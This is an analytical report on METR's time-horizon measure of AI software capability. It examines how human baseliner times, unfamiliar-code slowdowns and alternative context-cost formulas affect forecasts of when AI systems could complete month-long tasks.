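# How task size and unfamiliar code change the human time behind AI software forecasts

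## How forecasts turn human working hours into dates

Many forecasts of AI progress in software are based on the length of the jobs that an AI system can finish, measured by the working time a skilled person would need for the same job. The best-known version comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's central measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the human working time of tasks that a given AI system completes with a 50% success rate. The paper found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months across leading models released since 2019. Forecasters extend that trend to predict when AI systems will be able to finish longer jobs.

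The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an AI system can run unattended. AI agents (language models with software that lets them run commands and edit files) are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page for new measurements.

Forecasts use human time because benchmark scores can't be joined into a long trend line. AI systems tend to ace each new benchmark soon after its release, and scores on the harder replacement are not comparable with scores on the old one. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that human time puts very different tests on a common scale, since a task that takes a person an hour is presumably harder than one that takes a minute.

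### The tasks, and the people METR timed

The 2025 suite had 170 tasks from three sets. The shortest are 66 "software atomic actions", single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking which of four files is most likely to contain a password, based on their names. HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity problems, supplied 97 tasks that take 1 minute to 30 hours. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies on past data run much faster. RE-Bench added seven machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. A computer program scores every task.

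The designers wanted tasks that a person could reliably finish within a time limit from the instructions alone, so the tasks had to require little context. Kwa and colleagues define context as information that experienced employees use but that is neither in the task description nor known to most outside experts. For example, the maintainer of a software package remembers its past bugs, knows where things are in the code, and knows whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair. A test that depended on such knowledge would be unfair to an outsider, human or AI. The recorded hours are therefore an outsider's hours. METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as what a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours, and says its figures probably overestimate how long an expert would take to do equivalent work in a day job. On a handful of real issues in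 METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers.

METR calls the people it times baseliners. They are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Despite this expertise, each task is new to them. On HCAST, they worked in the same computing environment as the AI agents and earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating other baseliners' times. The 2025 paper drew on more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours.

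METR did not use this procedure for every task. Its staff timed the atomic actions with a web page that could record very short intervals. For RE-Bench, METR fixed the task length at eight hours and counted an AI run as a success if it matched the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the sample of people is exceedingly small and biased towards the researchers' peers. The bias could run in more than one direction. In a later note for METR, a main author of the 2025 paper acknowledges that top engineers, such as employees of AI laboratories, would be faster than the baseliners. Some of the measured time also has little to do with the problem itself. In recordings of 50 attempts, people doing tasks of 5 to 15 minutes spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

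The calculation excludes failed human attempts. On HCAST and RE-Bench, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded, and the success rate on longer tasks was often below half. Kwa and colleagues left failures out partly because many had causes that would not apply to a machine. For instance, the pay scheme made it worthwhile to give up early and move on to a more promising task. They acknowledge that excluding failures biases the measured times downward, most of all for long tasks.

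### Fitting the curve

Each agent attempts each task about eight times, and a logistic regression then relates its success rate to human time:

success = σ(β(log h − log t)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

Here t is the task's human time, the geometric mean of the successful baseliners' times. The regression estimates two numbers for each agent: h, the 50% time horizon, and β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, and σ(0) is one half.

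In an invented example, two baseliners finish a task in 40 and 90 minutes and a third gives up. Only the successful attempts count, so t is the square root of 40 × 90, or 60 minutes. An agent solves this task in 5 runs out of 10, a 15-minute task in 8 out of 10, and a four-hour task in 2 out of 10. With natural logarithms, h = 60 minutes and β = 1 reproduce all three rates. At 15 minutes, log 60 − log 15 is about 1.39, and σ(1.39) is 0.8. At 240 minutes, the difference is about −1.39, and σ(−1.39) is 0.2. Real results scatter around the curve, so the regression finds the values of h and β that fit best overall.

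The same curve also gives an 80% horizon, the task length at which predicted success is 80%. In the example, this is 15 minutes, a quarter of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to β between about 1 and 0.77 (own arithmetic). Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low bar, so the chart does not address reliability. He is right about the level of the horizon, but its growth rate hardly changes, with a doubling time of 204 days at 80% and 207 days at 50%. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks because both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve.

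A more problematic assumption is that difficulty for an AI system rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) relaxes this assumption, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. The resulting curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

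### From a horizon to a date

The extrapolation needs a current horizon, a target and a doubling time. A common target is one working month, or 167 hours. The number of doublings remaining is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the target to the current horizon. Multiplying that number by the doubling time gives the time until the horizon reaches the target.

OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, has a horizon of 110 minutes. A working month is 91 times longer, or 6.5 doublings. At 207 days per doubling, the horizon would reach a working month in about 3.7 years, at the end of 2028 (own arithmetic). Kwa and colleagues' central estimate was mid-2029, which is later because they extrapolated from the fitted trend and o3 was above it. Their 80% interval was about two years wide, but it left out future changes in the trend and the question of whether the tasks resemble real work, which they considered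 the larger part of the uncertainty.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes one such forecast. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised this to a median of 24 hours in case the recent trend was faster. Opus 4.6, which followed less than three months after Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about 12 hours, and by early March Cotra thought her forecast was much too conservative.

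### Measurements in late 2026

The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 has a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reported that Claude Mythos Preview, which replaced Opus 4.6 at the top of the chart, reached roughly 16 hours, the upper edge of METR's range. When METR added Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the model at about 4 hours at 80% success. For the newest systems, Naam cites an estimate of 30 to 40 hours by Benjamin Todd, founder of 80,000 Hours. That estimate is itself an extrapolation from Anthropic's internal index of model capability.

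METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. It adds more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse on work that called for judgment. For example, AI systems designed evaluations for METR staff, who found none of them useful.

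Estimates of the doubling time differ by more than a factor of two. The 2025 paper's estimate is 207 days for 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 release with more long tasks, gave 89 days for the period since 2024, though in March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake that affected its measurements. Newsroom America gives four months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January release, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 110 days (own arithmetic). It predicts that growth will return to a slower pace once reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, takes up a sizable share of computing budgets.

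To show how much these disagreements matter, the table gives the approximate month in which the best horizon would reach 167 hours, starting from Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It uses the central estimate and both ends of the confidence interval (own arithmetic).

| Doubling time | Starting from 5.3 hours | Starting from 12 hours | Starting from 66 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | April 2027 | January 2027 | June 2026 |
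| 4 months | October 2027 | May 2027 | July 2026 |
| 207 days | December 2028 | April 2028 | November 2026 |

Uncertainty about the starting horizon moves the forecast date about as much as the choice of doubling time does. Much of that uncertainty comes from a shortage of long tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took contractors eight hours or less. A model with a 12-hour horizon therefore solves most of the tasks METR can give it.

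Long tasks often lack a measured human time. In the 2025 paper, 21 tasks had only researchers' estimates. That is a modest share of the suite, but these tasks are concentrated among the longer ones. In the note for METR, the author says that most of the longer tasks have no baselines, but argues that the doubling time should still hold. The tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, and even an error that grew with length would be small compared with that range. The author also reports a colleague's concern. Tom Cunningham worries that if METR systematically misjudges the length of long tasks, it could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. For forecasts, I give this worry more weight than the reassurance, because estimates of the current pace rely on recent models, whose horizons depend on those long tasks.

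ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested part of this by carrying the uncertainty in human times through to the final results. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons changed more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people shifted them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The available data could not show whether stronger baseliners had worked on the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

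Other ways of assigning the hours give different results. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from open-source projects, estimates the time for an engineer who has had a few hours to get to know the code. Using these estimates, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of around 70 days, against 143 days on their own suite for 2024 models, but they suspect that the estimates are too short for the easiest issues in particular. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents inside the company completed 46% of research tasks with an estimated human time of two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. That would put the 50% mark at a few hours, far below the 16 hours or more on METR's chart. Naam attributes the gap mainly to the messiness of real work, but the two sets of hours also come from different jobs and different estimation methods.

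Under the formula, a difference in human speed changes the trend only if it varies with task length. If another group of people were three times faster on every task, every horizon would fall to a third and the doubling time would stay the same. If their advantage were larger on short tasks than on long ones, or the reverse, the doubling time would change too. If the hours on the axis depend on whom METR timed and on the size of the job, it is unclear what the trend line measures.

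## What unfamiliar code cost people in METR's experiments

METR's comparison of outside contractors with the maintainers of its own code is the most direct evidence that the recorded hours depend on who does the work. For each issue that both groups attempted, the maintainers needed 5 to 20 minutes and the contractors needed more than an hour.

Kwa and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to context. An outsider as able as the maintainer still has to search for what the maintainer remembers. Their definition of context excludes general expertise, because most external experts have it, even if a particular contractor does not.

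A task's low-context time is the time a skilled newcomer to the project needs, and its high-context time is the time someone who already knows the project needs. Two measures of the effect of unfamiliar code are the context multiplier, which is low-context time divided by high-context time, and the context cost, which is low-context time minus high-context time.

### Issues from METR's own code

The experiment used five recent issues (bug reports or change requests) from an internal repository. One issue described two unrelated pieces of work, so Kwa and colleagues split it in two, making six tasks. METR's staff had to do this work anyway, and nobody had simplified it to make it fair to outsiders.

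Maintainers scored each solution by hand, as they would review a pull request, a proposed code change that someone must approve before it is merged. A solution scored 1 if it was ready to merge, 0.75 if it was mergeable despite small blemishes, 0.25 if it needed minor changes first, and 0 if it was wrong and needed a fundamental rewrite. The table lists all six tasks, and the context costs are this report's own calculations.

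| Task | Maintainer | Outside baseliner | Baseliner's score | Context multiplier | Context cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 1 | 16 | 76 min |
| Issue 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 0.25 | about 5.5 | 93 min |
| Issue 9, second part | 5 min | 69 min, on a slight variant | 1 | 14 | 64 min |
| Issue 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 0.75 | 18.6 | 88 min |
| Issue 10 | 20 min | no attempt | – | – | – |
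| Issue 9, first part | 235 min | no attempt | – | – | – |

Issue 1 is the cleanest comparison, since the maintainer and the baseliner both earned full marks. A plotting step had crashed because a file path did not exist. The maintainer fixed it in 5 minutes and the baseliner in 81.

Issue 11, the simplest for the maintainers, was to add simple comments to ten Python files. Typing ten comments takes a few minutes, so the baseliner probably spent most of the 93 minutes finding out what to write.

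The description of issue 8 was only a short title and one sentence about the "hierarchical bootstrapping" not reweighting runs. Bootstrapping estimates uncertainty by repeating a calculation on many random resamples of the data. A maintainer would know which resampling code the sentence referred to and which weights were missing. The baseliner had to work this out, and after 113 minutes had a solution that still needed changes. An acceptable solution would have taken longer, so the true multiplier for this issue is above 5.5.

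METR reports that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long, but the low end of that range comes from an unfinished solution. If only mergeable solutions counted, the range would be 14 to 18.6 times, and every remaining comparison would come from a five-minute job.

A reviewer's verdict is uncertain. In a later study, METR (2026) asked maintainers of three open-source projects to review human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68% of them. Maintainers who scored work on METR's own code were more consistent, with correlations of 88–91%, against 50–60% for contractors who scored the same kind of work. Contractors also took longer, at 8 minutes per submission against 3.5. That ratio of 2.3 (own arithmetic) is far below the ratios for writing the code. The slowdown from unfamiliar code therefore depends on the activity, and judging a finished change seems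 to require less knowledge of the project than making one.

The maintainers' times are a weak point too. They look rounded, and small errors matter when the divisor is five minutes. The multiplier for issue 11 would be 31 if the maintainer spent three minutes on it and 13 if they spent seven (own arithmetic). Maintainers may also have had an unrecorded head start, since someone who runs into a bug at work has already seen where it occurs and may have thought of a fix before starting to write it.

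Across the four pairs, maintainers spent a total of 35 minutes and baseliners 356, about ten times as long. All six tasks took maintainers 290 minutes, so the four pairs account for only 12% of that time (own arithmetic). Most of the rest went to the 235-minute task that no baseliner attempted. Applying METR's range to a half-day job therefore means extrapolating from jobs of 20 minutes or less.

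### Context or skill

Albanie, commenting on the paper in an online forum, also uses about ten as a working figure and attributes it mainly to onboarding. The maintainers had learned the code, its history and its tools before the clock started, while the contractors had to learn some of this during the task. He adds in a footnote that METR presumably selects its employees for skill at such work, which would make them faster even on code that nobody knew.

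Across the whole benchmark, Kwa and colleagues expect baseliners' lack of context to lengthen the measured times, and their skill, which is probably greater than the average software engineer's, to shorten them. On the internal issues, the maintainers certainly had more context than the baseliners and may also have been more skilled, so the multiplier could reflect both advantages.

Differences in skill are unlikely to account for most of the slowdown. ErnestScribbler's check of the benchmark implies that people's times typically differ by a factor of about 2.3. The smallest multiplier on the internal issues is more than twice that, and the slowdown appears in all four pairs. Four pairs are too few to reliably estimate how much of the slowdown would remain if the two groups were equally skilled. A better test would time the same person on similar issues before and after several months on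 the project.

The blogger tuesdaybornwhale, in *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks*, argues that METR draws too weak a conclusion from its own result. On this view, most software development depends on context, so forecasts about automating programming jobs should compare AI systems with people who know the code, on tasks that require knowing it. METR addressed the problem by designing tasks that need little context, but tuesdaybornwhale thinks it should have given the baseliners more context instead. This is a good argument about whether an AI system can replace a maintainer, but it is weaker for predicting which tasks AI systems will complete, because the systems' results on the internal issues fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'.

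### Re-timing SWE-bench Verified

METR's other comparison is between estimated and actual times. SWE-bench Verified's annotators labelled each issue with one of four time ranges, assuming an engineer with a few hours' familiarity with the codebase. To check these labels, METR had baseliners make seven attempts at six of the tasks.

Four of the tasks were labelled as fixes of less than 15 minutes. They took baseliners 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, with a geometric mean of 32.9. The other two were labelled as 1 to 4 hours and took 131.6 minutes on average. METR tested no tasks labelled as 15 minutes to 1 hour or as more than 4 hours.

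To compare these times with the labels, METR represented each range by the geometric mean of its two ends. This is 120 minutes for the range of 1 to 4 hours and 3.9 minutes for the shortest range, which corresponds to a lower end of one minute. On these figures, baseliners took 8.4 times as long as the label on the short tasks and 1.1 times as long on the long ones (own arithmetic).

The first ratio depends heavily on the single number chosen to represent each label, since "less than 15 minutes" could also mean 14 minutes. If all four short tasks were at the top of their range, baseliners would have taken only 2.2 times as long as the annotators expected. If both long tasks were at the bottom of theirs, the ratio would also be 2.2 (own arithmetic). The real estimates probably lie inside the ranges, so a larger ratio on short tasks still seems more likely, but the labels are too broad to establish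 it from six tasks.

It's also unclear how much context the labels assume. Kwa and colleagues say they are meant to represent a high-context maintainer's time, but the imagined engineer has only a few hours of familiarity with the code, much less than a maintainer has. That engineer has still done the initial reading that counts toward a baseliner's time, so the 8.4 is not a context multiplier in the same sense as the figures from METR's own code.

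The pattern in the SWE-bench check may not reflect familiarity with the code at all. If annotators underestimated small jobs, the same pattern would appear even among engineers who knew the code well. The internal issues don't have this problem, because METR recorded real working times for both groups. I'd rely on them for the claim that unfamiliar code slows people down a lot, and use the SWE-bench check only as a sign that the effect isn't limited to METR's repository.

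### What the extra time went on

A contractor who takes 81 minutes over a five-minute fix may spend some of that time on set-up, such as getting the code to run, reading the instructions and finding out how to submit an answer. Some may go to learning or recalling general tools and techniques, and the rest to learning this particular codebase, including where things are and why they are that way. Only knowledge of the codebase clearly fits METR's definition of context, but the measured time includes all three.

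In METR's recordings of tasks that took 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25–75% of the time on instructions and submission, or about 1 to 11 minutes (own arithmetic). Kwa and colleagues describe this set-up time as a fixed overhead that does not depend on how hard the task is. For the atomic actions, which last only seconds, they removed most of it by starting the clock after people had read the general instructions.

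If the internal issues had carried the same overhead, it would explain at most 11 of the 64 to 93 extra minutes attributed to missing context, leaving at least 53 minutes in every pair (own arithmetic). However, a real repository can be much harder to set up than a benchmark task. One participant in *Echoes of AI* (2025), an experiment in which developers extended existing code, reported about six additional hours of non-essential work on the programming environment, much longer than any time in METR's table. The participant had not used Java for years, so lack of practice with the tools probably added to the delay.

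Set-up is the easiest part of the slowdown to remove. When METR (2025) tested AI agents on issues from two open-source projects, its staff built and checked a working environment for each task beforehand, so the agents could start immediately, as a maintainer would. Doing the same for human newcomers would show how much of the slowdown remains without set-up.

The effect of general knowledge is harder to isolate. In the 50 recordings, baseliners spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to do port forwarding (redirecting network traffic). The tasks were designed to need little context, and port forwarding works much the same way in any project, so most of this time went to making up for rusty or missing expertise. A newcomer would also need that time on brand-new code with no maintainers.

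The same thing happened on METR's own issues. Contractors asked "what is DVC?" and "what is bootstrapping again?" DVC (Data Version Control) is a program that tracks data files and reruns the steps that process them. A contractor who had used it elsewhere would not have needed to ask, even without having seen METR's code. The contractor who asked the second question seems to have once known the answer. METR does not report how many such questions contractors asked or estimate how many minutes they took.

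In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, METR researcher David Rein says a baseliner may fail because they happen not to have used a tool that is important for the task. This is one of his reasons for leaving failed attempts out of the human times. Excluding them solves only part of the problem, because when someone loses an hour to an unfamiliar tool but still finishes, that hour stays in the average.

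Issue 11 is the best evidence that knowing the codebase matters separately from knowing the tools, because writing a comment takes almost no skill with tools but requires knowing what the code is for. The AI systems' results also suggest that the two kinds of knowledge are separable, since the models could use the tools but still had trouble with the larger context of the repository. However, nobody broke down the 93 minutes into time spent on installation, tools and reading code.

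The recordings therefore separate time spent on instructions and submission from the rest of the work, but only for short benchmark tasks. The internal issues show that the total slowdown is large. Neither source separates the effects of tool knowledge and codebase knowledge on the same task, which matters when applying the multiplier elsewhere. Someone who learns DVC can use it in every later project, and a working installation lasts for many issues, but developers may have to learn more about a codebase each time they move to a new part of it.

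METR could study this with a modest experiment that times contractors on a series of similar issues in one repository and maintainers on a matched set. The contractors would already know the relevant tools and start with a working installation, so any extra time they took on the first issue compared with maintainers would come mostly from not knowing the codebase. Their times on later issues would show how quickly that gap shrinks.

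### Timings since the 2025 paper

No experiment published since then appears to have timed both newcomers and maintainers on the same issues, though several studies have timed one group or the other.

METR's 2025 test of AI agents used 18 real issues of the lengths that the internal experiment mostly lacks. They had taken maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, averaging 1.3 hours. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, which has 8 million lines of code, and three from hypothesis, which has 100,000. METR's staff reviewed all the issues and judged that none required private knowledge, because the projects hold their discussions in public. A newcomer could in principle read everything the maintainers knew. The issues would therefore be a good test of how long that takes, but METR timed no newcomers on them.

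The issues came from METR's randomised trial of AI tools, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). On average, its participants had worked on their repositories for five years and made 1,500 commits (recorded changes). The trial compared work with and without AI, but all the participants knew the code, so it produced many high-context times and no low-context ones.

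In its 2026 study of 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, METR asked four maintainers how long they would need to write a proper fix from scratch. Their answers are estimates, but they come from people who know the projects, and they could replace the annotators' broad ranges. If METR then timed outsiders on the same issues, it could compare them with maintainers on many more tasks than the six in the 2025 paper.

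*GazePrinter* (2026), a study of a tool that shows novices where experts look when they read code, reports a survey on how long people expected to need to understand a new codebase. Fourteen people said hours and 8 said days. Most respondents were novices, and they said the time depended largely on the size of the codebase. An hour of extra work seems modest by comparison, but these estimates are for understanding a whole codebase, whereas METR's contractors only had to understand enough to fix one issue.

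Epoch AI, a research institute, uses a language model to estimate how long a person would have needed to complete a pull request without AI help. On 20 randomly chosen pull requests, letting the model reason for longer changed the median estimate by only 10.1%. The method is fairly consistent, but its estimates could still be wrong, and it can't replace timing someone who is new to the code.

New human timings are also becoming harder to collect. METR (2026) started another study of developer productivity in August 2025 and found that significantly more developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Newcomers may be no easier to recruit. In the *GazePrinter* survey, AI was already the most common resource for understanding programs, at 57.5%, ahead of Google at 35%. If newcomers now ask an AI system what DVC is and where to find a function, unfamiliar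 code may slow them less than it slowed METR's contractors, and an experiment that bans AI would measure a way of working that is becoming less common.

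## Why the penalty may shrink as tasks get longer

METR's four timed pairs come from jobs of 20 minutes or less, while many forecasts concern month-long jobs, which are 500 times longer. A forecaster correcting for unfamiliar code therefore has to decide how the penalty changes over that range.

In 2025, Steve Newman, who writes Second Thoughts, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagreed about this in the comments on Newman's essay about METR's paper. Kwa and colleagues thank both for feedback on drafts of the paper.

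### Newman's multiplier and Greenblatt's reply

Newman compares METR's baseliners to a new hire on the first day of work. He attributes the 5- to 18-fold slowdown on METR's internal issues to missing context, because the contractors were highly skilled, and assumes the baseliners on the benchmark tasks had the same handicap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes, so Newman suggests someone who knew the code might do the same work in 3 to 10 minutes. In his forecast, he applies a single factor of ten to much longer tasks as well.

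The assumption about the benchmark is doubtful even without considering task length, because the benchmark tasks need little context. Kwa and colleagues think this partly offsets the baseliners' disadvantage. If a task is self-contained, an insider knows little that an outsider would have to look up, so a task that takes an outsider 50 minutes may take an insider almost as long.

Greenblatt objects to applying the ratio to longer tasks. He thinks the ratio is so high because the maintainers brought knowledge built up over months to jobs of perhaps ten minutes to an hour. A contractor has to learn some of that first, which takes a very long time compared with a five-minute fix but not compared with a month of work. He estimates that a job that takes an insider one month would typically take a newcomer two months, including the time to learn, or perhaps six months in particularly tricky domains.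 Applying METR's ratio to the same job would give 5 to 18 months.

Greenblatt's example is adding an optimisation pass to LLVM, a toolkit for building compilers (programs that translate source code into machine instructions). He thinks already having the context would make someone 2 to 4 times faster at a job like this, but would make almost no difference on some month-long tasks. He treats general compiler experience as a separate advantage that does not carry over cleanly to comparisons with AI systems.

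These figures are informed guesses and not entirely consistent. Six months for a one-month job is a ratio of six, above his range of 2 to 4 but within METR's range of 5 to 18. In the hardest domains, his upper figure would leave the penalty about as large as it was on METR's issue 8. He also expects missing context to make AI systems with horizons of 8 to 32 hours substantially less useful, so he expects the problem to persist beyond a day's work.

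Newman agreed that the gap between newcomers and insiders should narrow as tasks get longer, and that discounting the multiplier might be the right way to account for this. He still thought current horizons should be lowered, and he was unsure whether the gap had begun to narrow at the task lengths METR had measured.

If the penalty has begun to shrink, AI systems may be improving faster than the recorded hours suggest. Suppose two tasks take a newcomer 10 and 20 minutes. An insider skips most of the learning, so the longer task might take the insider more than twice as long as the shorter one. An AI system that progressed from the shorter task to the longer one would have doubled its horizon in newcomers' time and more than doubled it in insiders' time.

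Newman also considered the opposite possibility, that people might not have time to absorb much context during a task of an hour or less. If so, learning on the job would not yet have helped the people AI systems were compared with as the systems advanced from tasks of 1 minute to 4, 16 and 64 minutes, and the ratio would have stayed about the same. It would start to fall only on longer tasks. Newman wished for more timings of people with high and low context, on more kinds of problem and over a wider range of lengths.

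### Three formulas for the cost of learning the code

The disagreement is easier to test when stated as a choice between formulas. H is a task's high-context time, and L is its low-context time.

- Constant multiplier: L = m × H
- Fixed cost: L = H + c
- Growing cost: L = H + k × H^a, with a between 0 and 1

If unfamiliar code multiplies the time a task takes by a constant, the amount a newcomer has to learn grows in proportion to the job, and nothing learned in the first half makes the second half easier. If it adds a fixed amount of time instead, the newcomer spends that time once, for example on getting the code to run and finding out where things are, and then works at an insider's speed.

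The growing-cost formula lies between these. A larger job involves more of the code, so the newcomer has more to learn, but some of what they learn for one part also helps with the next. The time spent learning therefore grows more slowly than the job does.

The exponent a determines how quickly the penalty shrinks as tasks get longer. At a = 0, the extra time is the same for every task, and at a = 1, it is proportional to task length, which gives a constant multiplier of m = 1 + k. Newman's forecast implicitly uses a = 1, but Greenblatt argues that a is lower.

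### Testing the formulas on METR's pairs

METR's contractors needed 76, 93, 64 and 88 minutes more than the maintainers, an average of 80. The largest difference is about one and a half times the smallest, while the largest ratio of contractor time to maintainer time is more than three times the smallest (own arithmetic). Adding about 80 minutes to the maintainers' time therefore fits the data better than multiplying it by any single ratio.

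The test is weaker than its four data points suggest, because the maintainer took five minutes in three of the pairs. Each formula makes a single prediction for all five-minute jobs, so the differences among these three can't show which formula is right. All the evidence about length comes from issue 8, which took the maintainer 20 minutes.

We can fit the formulas to the five-minute jobs and then predict the time for issue 8. Contractors averaged 81 minutes on the five-minute jobs, which is 16.2 times as long, or 76 minutes longer. With a constant ratio, issue 8 should have taken a contractor 324 minutes, and with a fixed addition, 96. The contractor worked on it for 113 minutes (own arithmetic).

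That contractor's solution was not yet ready to merge, so the full job would have taken longer than 113 minutes. The constant ratio would give a closer estimate than the fixed cost only if the remaining changes took more than another hour and a half (own arithmetic), which would be a long time for changes the reviewer considered minor.

Rounding in the maintainers' times also distorts differences less than it distorts ratios. If the maintainer of issue 11 took three minutes instead of the recorded five, the difference rises only from 88 minutes to 90.

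The growing-cost formula can't fail this test because it has two adjustable numbers and the maintainers' times take only two values. An exponent of 0.15, which makes the cost nearly fixed, fits the average five-minute job and issue 8 exactly. If the contractor had needed another 40 minutes to finish issue 8, the exponent would be 0.4 (own arithmetic). Differences between people matter at least as much. Given the typical 2.3-fold spread that ErnestScribbler found, a slower or faster contractor on issue 8 could have changed the result completely. Four pairs from one repository are too few to show which formula is right.

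METR's small check of SWE-bench Verified adds only a little support for a fixed time penalty. Baseliners took 29 minutes longer than the rough estimates on the short tasks and 12 minutes longer on the long ones (own arithmetic), so the extra time did not grow with task length.

The 80-minute penalty for learning unfamiliar code doesn't apply to the benchmark, because outsiders finish some of its tasks in under ten minutes. Subtracting 80 minutes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50-minute horizon would also give a negative time. The figure describes real issues in an existing repository, so a forecaster can't use it to convert benchmark times into insiders' times.

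### What the formulas imply for longer jobs

The formulas give similar results for a five-minute job but very different ones for a day's work. The table shows the context multiplier at several task lengths, using Newman's factor of ten, a fixed 80 minutes of extra time, and extra time that grows with the task and matches Greenblatt's estimate of two months for a one-month job (own arithmetic).

| Maintainer's time | Constant multiplier | Fixed cost | Growing cost (a = 2/3) |
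|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 10 | 17 | 13.6 |
| 20 minutes | 10 | 5 | 8.9 |
| 1 hour | 10 | 2.3 | 6.5 |
| 8 hours | 10 | 1.17 | 3.8 |
| 40 hours | 10 | 1.03 | 2.6 |
| 167 hours (one month) | 10 | 1.008 | 2 |

Unfamiliar code usually adds more time to larger changes, because they require more knowledge of the project. It therefore matters more in a month-long job than a fixed delay would. An extra 80 minutes was enough for the contractors to repair a plotting step or write comments in ten files. Adding an optimisation pass to a compiler requires knowing how the existing passes depend on one another, what the tests cover and which designs the project has already rejected, and learning this takes far longer than 80 minutes.

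Greenblatt's estimate implies that a newcomer's extra time grows with the length of the job raised to a power of about two-thirds. If a one-month job takes a newcomer two months, the extra time is 167 hours, or 10,020 minutes. On METR's issues, the extra time averaged 80 minutes for jobs that took maintainers about 7 minutes (the geometric mean of their four times). Between these two points, the job becomes about 1,400 times longer and the extra time about 125 times larger, so the exponent is log 125 divided by log 1,400 (own arithmetic).

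With this exponent, the newcomer's extra time increases 4.6-fold when a job is ten times longer. The multiplier is 1 + (167/H)^(1/3), with H in hours. For an eight-hour job, 167/8 is about 21, whose cube root is about 2.8, so the multiplier is 3.8.

Greenblatt's higher figures of four and six months give higher exponents, 0.82 and 0.89 (own arithmetic). All of these exponents are closer to 1, which would mean a constant multiplier, than to 0, which would mean a fixed amount of extra time. Task lengths range from minutes to a month, so even an exponent slightly below 1 makes the penalty much smaller for the longest tasks. Greenblatt can therefore be right about month-long tasks even if the ratio falls only slowly on shorter ones.

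The two-thirds exponent fits METR's pairs less well than the fixed time penalty does. It gives 68 minutes for a five-minute job, where contractors averaged 81, and 179 minutes for issue 8, where the contractor had spent 113 without quite finishing (own arithmetic). The exponent depends on Greenblatt's guess at one end and four timings at the other, with no measurements in between.

The 235-minute task that no contractor attempted could have filled this gap. A contractor would have needed about 39 hours if unfamiliar code multiplied the time by ten, 18 hours if the extra time grew more slowly than task length, and just over 5 hours if the extra time was fixed (own arithmetic). Kwa and colleagues report that METR paid baseliners for up to 8 hours per task, so a contractor could have finished within the paid time only in the fixed case. Even an unfinished eight-hour attempt would have been informative,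 and a few such attempts would help more in estimating the exponent than many further five-minute issues.

### How long engineers take to get up to speed

Workplace studies cover longer periods than METR's experiment. Zhou and Mockus studied how developers become fluent in software projects, measuring productivity by the number of tasks they completed per month. In three small and medium projects, productivity rose with time on the project and levelled off within a few months. In a large project, it took up to 12 months to level off.

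These results are hard to reconcile with either extreme. If a newcomer needed only 80 minutes of learning, productivity would level off in the first week. With a constant multiplier of ten, a newcomer to a small project would take ten months to do an insider's one-month job, but developers on such projects reached their normal pace within a few months.

A simple calculation connects this learning curve to the multiplier. Suppose a newcomer starts at a fraction s of an insider's speed and speeds up steadily until reaching full speed after T months. If the job takes an insider H months and the newcomer finishes before reaching full speed, the newcomer's time t satisfies

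s × t + (1 − s) × t² / (2T) = H

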